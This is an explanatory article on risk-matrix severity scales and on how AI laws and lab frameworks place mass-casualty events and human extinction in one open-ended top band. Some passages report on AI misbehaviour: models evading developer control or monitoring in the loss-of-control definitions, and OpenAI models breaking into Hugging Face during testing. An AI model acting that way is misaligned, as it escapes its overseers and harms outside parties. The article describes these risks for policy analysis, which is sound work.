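# Severity scales that put mass-casualty events and human extinction in the same top category

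## How severity scales work and where they stop

A severity scale is an ordered list of levels, most often five, that an organisation uses to rate how bad an outcome would be. Companies, universities and government departments use these scales to compare risks, and nearly always pair them with a likelihood scale. The two scales form a grid called a risk matrix, or a "heat map" when the cells are coloured. The highest severity level has a name like "catastrophic", "severe" or "extreme". It usually has a lower limit but no upper limit, so a bankruptcy, an industrial disaster and human extinction can all receive the same rating.

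This hardly matters for a firm that worries about late deliveries and lawsuits, but it matters more for artificial intelligence, where the possible harms differ enormously in size. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) covers harms ranging from biased hiring software and self-driving car crashes to outcomes from which humanity never recovers. Anyone who puts all of these in one matrix has to decide what its top level means.

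### Building a risk matrix

Many companies use scales like those in *Risk Assessment in Practice* (Curtis and Carey, 2012), a guide written for COSO, an American body sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. Level 1 of the guide's likelihood scale, "rare", covers events that happen once in 100 years or less often. Level 2 covers events that happen between once in 100 years and once in 50, level 3 between once in 50 and once in 25, and level 4 between once in 25 and once in two. Level 5 covers anything more frequent.

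The severity scale, called "impact", runs from "incidental" to "extreme". Each level has separate descriptions for money, press coverage, regulators, injuries and staff. At level 1, the local press takes a brief interest and nobody is hurt. At level 3, people need out-patient treatment and the national press covers the story for a short time. The dollar amounts are blanks ("$X million") for each company to fill in. An event gets the rating of its most severe consequence, so an accident that costs little but kills someone still counts as extreme.

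The two scales make a grid of 25 cells, and each cell needs a value. The simplest method is to multiply the two levels, as Fleming College in Canada does. With Curtis and Carey's labels, the result looks like this:

| Likelihood | 1 Incidental | 2 Minor | 3 Moderate | 4 Major | 5 Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Frequent | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 4 Likely | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 Possible | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
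| 2 Unlikely | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 Rare | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Most organisations then colour the cells, from green at the bottom left to red at the top right. Some companies give severity more weight when assigning colours, so an extreme and possible event ranks as "very high" while a moderate and frequent one ranks only as "high", although both score 15.

The colours determine how an organisation handles each risk. In Curtis and Carey's worked example, a company rates 60 risks, and the 12 in the red zone go to the executives and the board. These include supply chain disruption, rated 4.8 for severity and 3.7 for likelihood, but not a write-down of assets, rated 1.6 and 2.7. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, the matrix also determines how senior a manager must be to accept a given risk, and it helps direct resources to the risks most in need of reduction. In *Risk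 criteria examples* (2026), guidance from VMIA, the state insurer of Victoria in Australia, the rating also determines how urgently an organisation reviews a risk.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found risk matrices in fields as different as terrorism analysis, highway construction and climate policy. They remain standard material for company boards. *From Guidance to Action*, a COSO guide by Luttenton, Samp and Stone (2026), introduces a fictional director who opens her papers to find "the familiar trio" of a heat map, a list of 25 top risks and a paragraph on risk appetite.

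### What the numbers mean

The levels of a severity scale are ordinal, which means they give only an order. In a race, the runner in second place is slower than the winner, but the placing is the same whether the gap is a tenth of a second or ten minutes. Likewise, level 5 is worse than level 4, but the scale doesn't measure by how much, and a score of 20 does not represent twice as much risk as a score of 10.

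Curtis and Carey warn that the numbers are labels and unfit for calculation, but add that some companies multiply them anyway to get a first ranking. Their own 4.8 for supply chain disruption looks like an average over several assessors, which is also a calculation. *MS IEC 31010:2021* (2021), Standards Malaysia's edition of an international standard on risk assessment techniques, rules out mathematical formulae on ordinal scales. But it also describes indices that combine ordinal scores, and advises users to check them against a system they already understand well. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) counts such arithmetic among 24 problems with risk matrices and recommends fully quantitative assessment instead.

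Designers can put some of the missing information back by spacing the levels evenly. Standards Malaysia advises that each level should generally be ten times the one before, and the UK Ministry of Defence describes the same spacing as typical of quantitative matrices. The level number then works as a logarithm. Suppose that, up to a constant factor, severity level $s$ stands for roughly $10^s$ deaths and frequency level $f$ for roughly $10^f$ events a year. The expected number of deaths a year is then $10^f \times 10^s = 10^{f+s}$, so the levels should be added, as they are in the International Maritime Organization's matrix for shipping.

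Even here the matrix is coarse, because two risks in the same cell can differ tenfold in frequency and tenfold in severity, and so a hundredfold in risk. But users know how coarse it is, as long as every level has both a lower and an upper limit.

### The open top band

The highest level of a severity scale, or top band, often has no upper limit. Georgetown University's *Impact, Likelihood and Velocity* uses a three-level scale. A "medium" financial impact is an annual loss of $1 million to $9.9 million, so the largest medium loss is about ten times the smallest. A "high" impact is any loss of $10 million or more. On Curtis and Carey's scale, level 1 has no stated minimum, but a loss cannot be less than zero. Levels 2, 3 and 4 each have a minimum and a maximum dollar amount, while level 5 has only a minimum.

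Standards Malaysia advises that a scale should extend from the "maximum credible consequence" down to the lowest consequence of interest. The New Zealand Government's *Using risk scales and matrices for your organisation* describes a procedure in which senior managers write down the worst credible impact and the smallest one that concerns them, and these become levels 5 and 1. Read literally, this advice would make the worst credible outcome the upper limit of the top band. But organisations tend to define the top band by a minimum. In the Malaysian standard's own partial example, the top row of the health and safety column reads "Multiple fatalities", which covers any number of deaths from two into the billions.

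A severity ceiling is the point above which worse outcomes no longer receive a higher rating. In the "Multiple fatalities" example, the ceiling is two deaths. If someone later adds an outcome to the list that the designers never thought credible, or never considered their concern, it still fits under "Multiple fatalities".

The lowest category on the likelihood scale is similarly open-ended. "Once in 100 years or less" covers both a flood that happens every 150 years and an asteroid impact that happens every million years. Events that are both very rare and very destructive therefore fall in the corner of the matrix where neither scale has an outer limit.

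### Four outcomes in one level

Suppose a company used Curtis and Carey's scale to rate four outcomes. A loss large enough to bankrupt or close the company would reach level 5 on the financial criterion, because any sensible value for "$X million" would be smaller than that loss. An accident with 1,000 deaths would reach level 5 on the safety criterion, which lists "fatalities" without a number, so a single death is enough. A pandemic with 10 million deaths and human extinction, with about eight billion, would also be rated 5 for the same reason.

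The pandemic causes 10,000 times as many deaths as the accident, and extinction causes about 800 times as many as the pandemic, or about eight million times as many as the accident. All three are rated 5, an extreme case of what risk analysts call range compression. The departure of "multiple senior leaders" is also rated 5, because an event has to meet only one criterion.

The guide's scale is an example for ordinary firms to adapt, and few companies would list extinction in their risk register. In the AI industry, however, some mass-casualty thresholds have no upper limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or at least several hundred billion dollars in economic damage.

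### Size and irreversibility

A mass-casualty event kills a large number of people, from about a thousand to many millions, but leaves most of humanity alive and its institutions working. A global catastrophe kills a substantial share of humanity or wrecks civilisation worldwide, but recovery remains possible. Grey and Segerie set the boundary between the two at about 10% of the world's population, counting people affected rather than people killed. A pandemic that killed ten million people, about an eighth of one per cent of humanity, would be a mass-casualty event if counted by deaths, but it could easily infect more than a tenth of the world, which would put it over their boundary.

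An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. People survive in the second case, as in Grey and Segerie's example of a totalitarian regime so stable that nobody can ever remove it.

Harm of any size is irreversible if no later effort can undo it. One worker's death is irreversible, though it is a small harm compared with a pandemic. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population. Those deaths were irreversible too, but the population grew back and European society went on. Whether a harm is irreversible therefore depends on whether one is considering the recovery of a person, a population or a civilisation. An existential catastrophe is irreversible for humanity as a whole, and it need not begin with a large death toll.

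A grid by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Grey and Segerie reproduce, separates scope from severity. Scope runs from a single person through a region and the whole world to all future generations. Severity for those affected is imperceptible, endurable or crushing. One person's death and the extinction of humanity are equally "crushing" but lie at opposite ends of the scope axis. A company's severity scale combines scope and severity into one number.

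The top level also tends to mix size with permanence. In the partial example from Standards Malaysia, the top row uses a number of deaths as its health criterion and "irreversible significant harm" as its environmental one, so two outcomes can share a level by meeting quite different criteria. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they asked 272 experts to rate AI risks. Their top level begins above one million deaths and also includes authoritarian lock-in, or permanent dictatorship. They concede in a footnote that lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths.

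Permanence matters for planning as well as for measuring harm. After an ordinary disaster, investigators find the cause and engineers change the design. Nobody can do this after an existential catastrophe, so Grey and Segerie hold that such risks call for prevention.

### Does the shared level matter?

Putting mass-casualty events and human extinction in the same top level arguably does little harm if closer study always follows and distinguishes a thousand deaths from eight billion. A matrix is a first screening step, and level 5 may only mean that a risk needs a closer look. The UK Ministry of Defence says a matrix can flag high-consequence issues for more detailed study but should not be the only technique for examining them. In Curtis and Carey's example, the company goes on to build probability models of its 12 highest risks.

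Luttenton and colleagues, who surveyed and interviewed risk managers, describe meetings that focus on the heat map, where executives negotiate ratings to move their own risks out of the red corner. A board with several risks in its top band still has to choose among them, because money and attention are limited. To find out whether it would choose differently if it could see how large each risk was, one could rank the same risks twice, once by level and once by estimates of probability and harm, and compare the two lists. Even if the lists differ, the people in charge might not act on the difference. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions.

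Published scales and national risk registers show where organisations set the upper limit of their scales and how they handled risks above it. Mathematical analysis can establish how wrong a ranking can be, while economic and ethical arguments concern how much worse extinction is than a mass-casualty event. Surveys record how experts use the top category, and experiments test how well people can judge very large harms.

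## What published scales put in their top band

Military engineers, aviation regulators and computer security specialists use severity scales whose top level begins at one death or a few. Recent AI laws and company policies either set a higher threshold, at 50 people or at thousands, or give no number. None of these documents has a separate level for human extinction, though some mention existential risk.

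One way to compare the scales is by the width of the top band, which is the worst possible outcome divided by the smallest outcome that reaches the band. Measured in deaths, the worst outcome is the death of everyone alive, about 8.3 billion people. A band that begins at a single death is therefore about 8.3 billion wide, or nearly ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The top level of Saeri and colleagues' survey scale begins above a million deaths, so it is about 8,300 wide, or nearly four orders of magnitude.

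### Engineering, aviation and computer security

MIL-STD-882E (2012), the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, has four severity categories. Losses below $100,000 are negligible, those below $1 million are marginal and those below $10 million are critical. "Catastrophic" begins at $10 million and has no upper limit. A hazard is also catastrophic if it could cause a single death, a permanent total disability or irreversible significant damage to the environment. A vehicle that might crush one mechanic is therefore in the same category as a weapon that might destroy a city by accident. The default table has no level above catastrophic, but the department allows a programme to use other definitions if it gets formal approval, so a team with an unusually dangerous system could add one.

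The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, has a five-level severity table in the fourth edition of its *Safety Management Manual* (2018). The top level, again "catastrophic", covers a destroyed aircraft and "multiple deaths". The table sets no upper limit, so if two deaths are enough, the band runs from two deaths to human extinction, a factor of about four billion. In practice the band is far narrower, because aircraft hold only so many people. The deadliest accident in aviation history, the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets on Tenerife, killed 583 people, which reduces the factor to about 290, or two and a half orders of magnitude. Regulators therefore lose little by leaving out an upper limit.

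SP 800-30 (2012), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to assessing information security risks, has a level above the one for a single catastrophe. An event rates "high" if it could have a severe or catastrophic effect on an organisation, on individuals or on the nation, and the guide includes loss of life among its examples of such an effect. An event rates "very high" if it could have several of these effects. The guide gives no number of deaths for either level, so the range of death tolls that the top level covers is undefined.

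NIST also offers a version of the scale that runs from 0 to 100, with "high" at 80 to 95 and "very high" at 96 to 100. An upper limit helps only if the scores below it are proportional to the harm. Here it makes the compression worse, because the worst event imaginable can score only 100, about 4% more than the mildest event rated "very high".

### Laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to the developers of the most capable AI models. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime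 without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

With 8.3 billion people alive, a threshold of 50 gives a width of

$$\frac{8.3 \times 10^9}{50} \approx 1.7 \times 10^8,$$

or about 170 million, which is eight orders of magnitude. But even a band this wide leaves some things out. A thousand separate incidents with ten deaths each would never reach the threshold. Neither would a permanent dictatorship that took power with little bloodshed and left property intact, although it would be an existential catastrophe.

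New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it close to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's figures. This halved the casualty threshold to 50 and so doubled the width of the band (the world's population divided by the threshold) from about 83 million to 170 million.

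The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has no casualty figure. It covers "systemic risk", which the act defines by a model's reach and its possible effects on health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Every signatory must assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. An appendix lists features that can make a risk systemic, including harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse. The code thus treats irreversibility separately from size, but has no higher level for harms that are both irreversible and global.

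OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets these laws, uses California's figures in both the US and Europe. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It omits serious injuries, which count towards the 50 in the California statute. The omission may have no practical effect, because the figures are examples within a broader definition, "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm".

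### OpenAI's changing definition

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, issued as a "beta" in December 2023, defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the severe harm or death of many individuals. The definition "includes, but is not limited to, existential risk". OpenAI tracked four areas (cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy) and graded each from low to critical based on what a model could do. The framework had no separate level for existential risk, so human extinction and a cyberattack that caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage both counted as "catastrophic".

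The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, made "severe harm" its central term. It set the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or the same hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage as before. Replacing the earlier "many individuals" with "thousands" gave the band a firmer lower limit. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the band spans a factor of about four million; if 1,000 is enough, it spans a factor of about eight million.

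OpenAI's 2025 definition no longer mentions existential risk. It still covers human extinction, which would exceed its threshold of thousands of deaths. A bloodless dictatorship counted as an existential risk under the 2023 wording, but under the 2025 wording it would count only if it also did enormous economic damage. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". The same reasoning would support a second, higher bar for risks thousands of times larger than those that only just reach the first.

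The framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical, which differ mainly by novelty rather than by the size of the harm. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, while a Critical one opens a new route "with no ready precedent". In biology, the new route does lead to a larger harm. A High model could help novices make known biological or chemical weapons, and a Critical one could help an expert create a new pathogen that might cause millions of deaths. For cybersecurity, the table mentions a possible "catastrophe" but gives no toll. For AI systems that improve themselves, it describes a loss of the ability to oversee and control them, again without a figure. The three Critical capabilities therefore share a label, although nobody has put their harms on a common scale.

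Permanence also appears in one of the five criteria that a risk must meet under the framework to be worth tracking closely. The harm must be either felt immediately or impossible to remedy, so a sudden disaster from which the world could recover meets this criterion just as an irreversible one does.

Since May 2026 OpenAI has had two thresholds at once, 50 deaths in the Frontier Governance Framework and "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework. An attack that killed 500 people would exceed the first but not the second. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" for its handling of the most serious risks, and OpenAI notes in the newer document that the older one may define catastrophic risk differently. Together the two thresholds come close to a graded scale, but the higher one, though 20 to 40 times the lower, is still millions of times below extinction.

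OpenAI is now changing its Preparedness Framework again. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI then found early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capabilities. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI considered the framework, most of which dates from 2023, unfit for the systems it was now building. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), covers monitoring, alignment and security but does not redefine severe harm.

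OpenAI continued to apply its existing thresholds. Its *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, designated Astra as the company's first model to meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described ongoing work on a framework for structured safety arguments. The April 2025 definition of severe harm therefore appears to remain in force while OpenAI revises the rules around it.

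### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

By contrast, Anthropic has replaced numerical examples of catastrophe with a verbal description. In September 2023, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. It uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning and that separate documents deal with the thresholds in laws such as SB 53.

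This definition sets a threshold far above 50 deaths, and it can include a permanent loss of freedom in which nobody dies. It still groups existential catastrophes with upheavals from which the world may recover. Because "fundamental destabilization" has no numerical threshold, careful readers could disagree about whether a given war or pandemic qualifies.

Anthropic's policy gives one benchmark for severity. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons covers those that could cause events comparable to or worse than COVID-19. Countries have reported about seven million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization, so a band running from there to human extinction would span a factor of about 1,200, or three orders of magnitude. Estimates that include unreported deaths are higher and would make the band narrower. Anthropic uses this benchmark only for that threshold, not to define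 catastrophic risk in general.

The statement of purpose in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, refers to "severe risks" from highly capable models but gives no comparable figure. The framework organises its safeguards around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose such a risk without further protection. Google DeepMind (2025) said the framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels, which *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent summary, places below the critical ones as an earlier warning. Extinction still shares a level with severe harms that fall short of it.

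### The thresholds side by side

The table shows the smallest outcome that reaches the top band in each document. The last two columns show the band's width in deaths and the dollar amount that counts as equivalent to one death. A dash means that the document doesn't give the figures needed to calculate the value.

| Document | Date | Where the top band begins | Anything higher distinguished? | Width | Dollars per death |
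|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | 2012 | One death or $10 million | No | 8.3 billion | $10 million |
| ICAO manual | 2018 | Multiple deaths | No | About 4 billion | – |
| NIST SP 800-30 | 2012 | Several severe or catastrophic effects | No | – | – |
| California SB 53 | In force January 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | No | 170 million | $20 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | In force January 2027 | As in California | No | 170 million | $20 million |
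| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | "Systemic risk" | No, but irreversibility is noted separately | – | – |
| OpenAI, first Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Deaths of "many", or hundreds of billions of dollars | Existential risk is named but has no level | – | – |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No | 4 to 8 million | About $100 million |
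| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | No | 170 million | $20 million |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | July 2026 | Existential threats or global destabilisation | Existential threats are named but have no level | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | April 2026 | "Severe risks" | No; the new levels are lower | – | – |

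Raising the threshold still leaves the top band wide. OpenAI's "thousands" is at least 20 times California's 50, but the band above it still spans between six and seven orders of magnitude. The top band would have to begin at 830 million deaths to span only a factor of ten, as in the evenly spaced scales that Standards Malaysia recommends.

### What the thresholds imply about money and lives

Under SB 53, either 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage meets the threshold, with the same legal effect. Dividing the damage by the deaths gives $20 million per death. The same calculation gives $10 million for MIL-STD-882E and for the RAISE Act before its amendment. Reading OpenAI's definition of severe harm as 2,000 deaths or $200 billion would give $100 million per death, but the wording is loose enough to allow anything from about $20 million to more than $400 million.

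These rates are probably a by-product of choosing round numbers, but the lower ones are close to figures that governments use on purpose. The US Department of Transportation, for example, has in recent years valued a prevented death at about $13 million. SB 53 also gives a serious injury the same weight as a death, which few economists would do.

The rates for converting deaths into dollars stop making sense for very large harms. At $20 million per death, human extinction would be equivalent to a loss of about $166 quadrillion, which is more than a thousand years of current world output and more than the value of all the property that could be damaged. So although either deaths or financial losses can put an event in the band, only deaths can bring it near the upper end.

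Alternative conditions also leave a gap just below the threshold. An incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither condition, although at $20 million per death it is equivalent to a loss of $1.7 billion. A rule that added the two kinds of harm would catch it. With $d$ deaths and $m$ dollars of damage, the rule would be

$$\frac{d}{50} + \frac{m}{10^9} > 1.$$

The left side is 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 for this incident. The legislators' version is easier to apply, and the gap is tolerable in a law that only has to identify which risks a developer must address.

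### Triggers and rankings

Whether a wide top band is a fault depends on its use. Some thresholds mark where duties begin. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that breaking its own framework can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation. The duty to publish is the same whether the risk is of 60 deaths or six billion. An upper limit would make the law worse by releasing developers from their duties where the possible harm was greatest.

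Other severity levels serve to rank risks. MIL-STD-882E combines severity with probability to determine which hazards are most serious and how senior an official must be to accept them. Because the top band is so wide, two equally likely catastrophic hazards get the same rating whatever their death tolls, and the rating leaves out information needed to rank them.

Most AI thresholds are triggers for action. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recounts that 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to define the points at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve company policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes capability thresholds as the points where a model would pose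 severe risk and require new mitigations. These policies then served as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

SB 53's threshold is a legal trigger and isn't meant to rank risks, so it is unfair to criticise the law for treating 51 deaths like extinction. The criticism becomes fair when a company or regulator uses the same threshold to set priorities. This could easily happen under the EU code, where signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and may present the results as a risk matrix. If the matrix's top level has no upper limit, the legal trigger is being used to rank risks. OpenAI says it already estimates probability and severity for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control.

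### Do companies rank risks above their triggers?

Companies' published scales mostly rank what a model can do. The Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for each of three risks. For weapons, Tier 3 means that a model can help an expert develop a dangerous new agent or can complete the whole production process by itself. For loss of control, Tier 3 means that a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can evade monitoring. Readers can't tell from the shared tier number which would do more harm. Still, there is a good reason to base triggers on abilities, since a developer can test for them before release but can't test for a death toll.

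*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* supports the impression that severity is less developed than probability. It scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company should state the greatest risk it will accept as a probability and a severity, but every company scored below 25% on defining this tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would still score only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation.

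These scores do not directly measure whether a company ranks harms above its trigger, and they predate the 2026 rewrites. They also cover written commitments, so a company may use finer scales internally. Still, a company that hasn't stated the maximum probability it will accept for a harm of 1,000 deaths is unlikely to have set a lower maximum for a million deaths and a still lower one for extinction. No current policy of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind is known to contain such a series of limits.

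There are partial exceptions. OpenAI prioritizes biological threats over chemical ones because of their "higher potential severity", even though both exceed the trigger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate arguments that safeguards would probably stop catastrophic harm from reversible threats and from irreversible ones, but it does not give the irreversible threats a higher severity level.

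A finer ranking would affect some decisions more than others. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to respond to any Critical capability by halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company can hardly respond more strongly than that, so ranking Critical capabilities by severity would make little difference to the halt. A finer ranking would matter more for High capabilities, which the company may release with protections, and for deciding which safeguards to build first.

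Raman and colleagues looked at how AI developers might set thresholds and chose not to recommend a standard severity scale. They point out that estimates for rare or unprecedented disasters depend on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. This makes it much harder to say whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in a million, but it is less of an obstacle to recording whether the harm is a thousand deaths or the death of everyone. They themselves advise developers to map the likelihood of intolerable outcomes to different levels of severity.

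## Why a company's scale stops at the company's own ruin

A company's severity scale usually measures harm to the company. Nothing worse can happen to a company than going out of business, so risk managers tend to set the top level at a loss that would close it. This works well unless the company can do much more damage than it is worth.

### Measuring harm against objectives

The main international standard on risk management, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and a consequence as an outcome that affects objectives. By this definition, an event that affects none of an organisation's objectives has no consequence for that organisation, whatever it does to other people. Under the 2018 edition, organisations should consider their own capacity when they set criteria for judging risks, but also their obligations and the views of stakeholders, so a company may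 choose to count harm to the public.

Standards Malaysia's advice to begin a scale at the "maximum credible consequence" comes from the companion standard on techniques, IEC 31010, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2019) publishes jointly with ISO. Under ISO 31000's definitions, the top of such a scale is the worst credible effect on the organisation's own objectives, which for most companies is closure. According to a note in the previous edition, IEC's *Risk management* (2009), the text is a general standard and any reference to safety in it is purely informative.

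Limiting ratings to "credible" consequences can shorten the scale further. Engineers using Cenosco's *Step 6 Rate Consequences of Failure (Civil)*, a handbook for industrial inspection software, pick a "high but still credible consequence", set so that roughly four out of five failures turn out milder. The fifth may be worse than its rating, and the worst 1% of failures don't affect the rating at all. This is tolerable for a cracked foundation, but it would be a poor rule for AI if most of the expected harm lies in that worst 1%.

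A company's risk capacity is the largest loss it could absorb and still operate. Its risk appetite, which is normally smaller, is the amount of risk it is willing to take to pursue its goals. Suppose a firm with a net worth of $500 billion decides that a loss of $100 billion would threaten its survival, and starts its top band there. The firm can't lose more than $500 billion, so for its owners the top band spans only a factor of five. The band is far wider when measured by the harm to everybody else. Few designers of corporate scales seem troubled by the missing upper limit, perhaps because their company's losses are already limited by its net worth.

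### The judgment-proof problem

Economists have a name for the gap between what a company can destroy and what it can lose. A party is "judgment-proof" if it can't pay in full what a court orders it to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens the incentive to avoid harm. If a firm with net worth $W$ causes harm $H$ and a court holds it liable for all of it, the firm's loss is

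$$L = \min(W, H).$$

Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility risks only its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the danger and then spend too little on safety.

Suppose a firm worth $500 billion could cause $50 trillion of harm, roughly half a year of world output, and a safety measure would cut the chance of that harm by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth 0.001 × $50 trillion, or $50 billion, to society. It is worth only 0.001 × $500 billion, or $0.5 billion, to the firm, which can lose no more than its own value. If the measure costs $2 billion, society would gain 25 times the cost, but a firm that looked only at its own losses would turn it down.

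| Size of the harm | Value to society of a 0.1-point cut in its probability | Value to a firm worth $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 million | $5 million |
| $500 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| $5 trillion | $5 billion | $500 million |
| $50 trillion | $50 billion | $500 million |

The firm's interest and society's are the same for harms up to $500 billion, which is the firm's net worth. The firm can't lose more than that, so a severity scale based on its losses rates all larger harms the same.

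Shavell's model also predicts how much a firm will spend on safety. Let $x$ be spending on precautions and $p(x)$ the probability of disaster. The best outcome for society minimises $x + p(x)H$, but an uninsured firm that cares only about its expected wealth minimises $x + p(x)W$. Suppose the disaster has a 10% chance without precautions and each $1 billion of spending halves it. The firm spends about $5.1 billion, which reduces the chance to one in 350. The best amount for society is $11.8 billion, which reduces it to one in 35,000. The firm saves $6.7 billion by spending less, but leaves an expected harm of about $144 billion, nearly all of which falls on other people.

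These figures assume strict liability, under which the firm pays whenever it causes harm. Shavell found the problem milder under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes proper care then owes nothing. But a poor enough firm will still choose to be negligent. In the example, proper care costs $11.8 billion, while carelessness costs $5.1 billion plus an expected loss of $1.4 billion. The firm would need a net worth of about $18 trillion to prefer proper care.

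### A prospectus that mentions extinction

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October 2026. In it, the company warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning appears in over 90 pages of risk factors that also cover cloud computing contracts and minimum payments (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

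The prospectus measures such harms by what they would cost Anthropic. Chakravorti (2026) made this criticism in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, after comparing the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he had assembled with Oxfam. The prospectus presents catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents as possible expenses for the company. It also lists the company's public warnings as a risk factor, since plaintiffs might quote them in court. The passages that Nolan and Mills quote include no probability or death toll. They come closest to indicating size when they say that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to pay after a catastrophic AI incident.

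This is not fair evidence of how Anthropic ranks risks internally. American securities rules require a prospectus to list what makes the shares risky, and investors can lose only what they paid for them, so for an investor, extinction belongs beside a ruinous computing contract. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, makes a different criticism that is harder to answer: the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

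Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover losses to everyone outside the company. It might still leave out the largest losses. His register draws on investigations, court cases, news and technical reports, and he describes it as a record of losses that people have already suffered, so it can't include extinction.

### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

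No court can collect damages after human extinction. The law professor Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. Weil wants courts to charge for these risks early, through punitive damages in smaller cases. If an AI system causes an accident that its developer can pay for, and the accident reveals that the system could have done far worse, the developer would pay for that risk too.

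In a simple version, an AI project has a 1% chance of a smaller accident that the developer can afford to pay for and a 0.001% chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe's expected cost is $500 million. Punitive damages of $50 billion after the smaller accident would give the developer the same expected payment, since 1% of $50 billion is $500 million. But if the catastrophe is more likely, the firm's worth again limits what it can pay. At 0.01%, the damages would have to be $500 billion, the entire worth of the firm in the earlier example. For such a firm, punitive damages can cover the full expected cost of the catastrophe only if the smaller accident is at least 100 times as likely.

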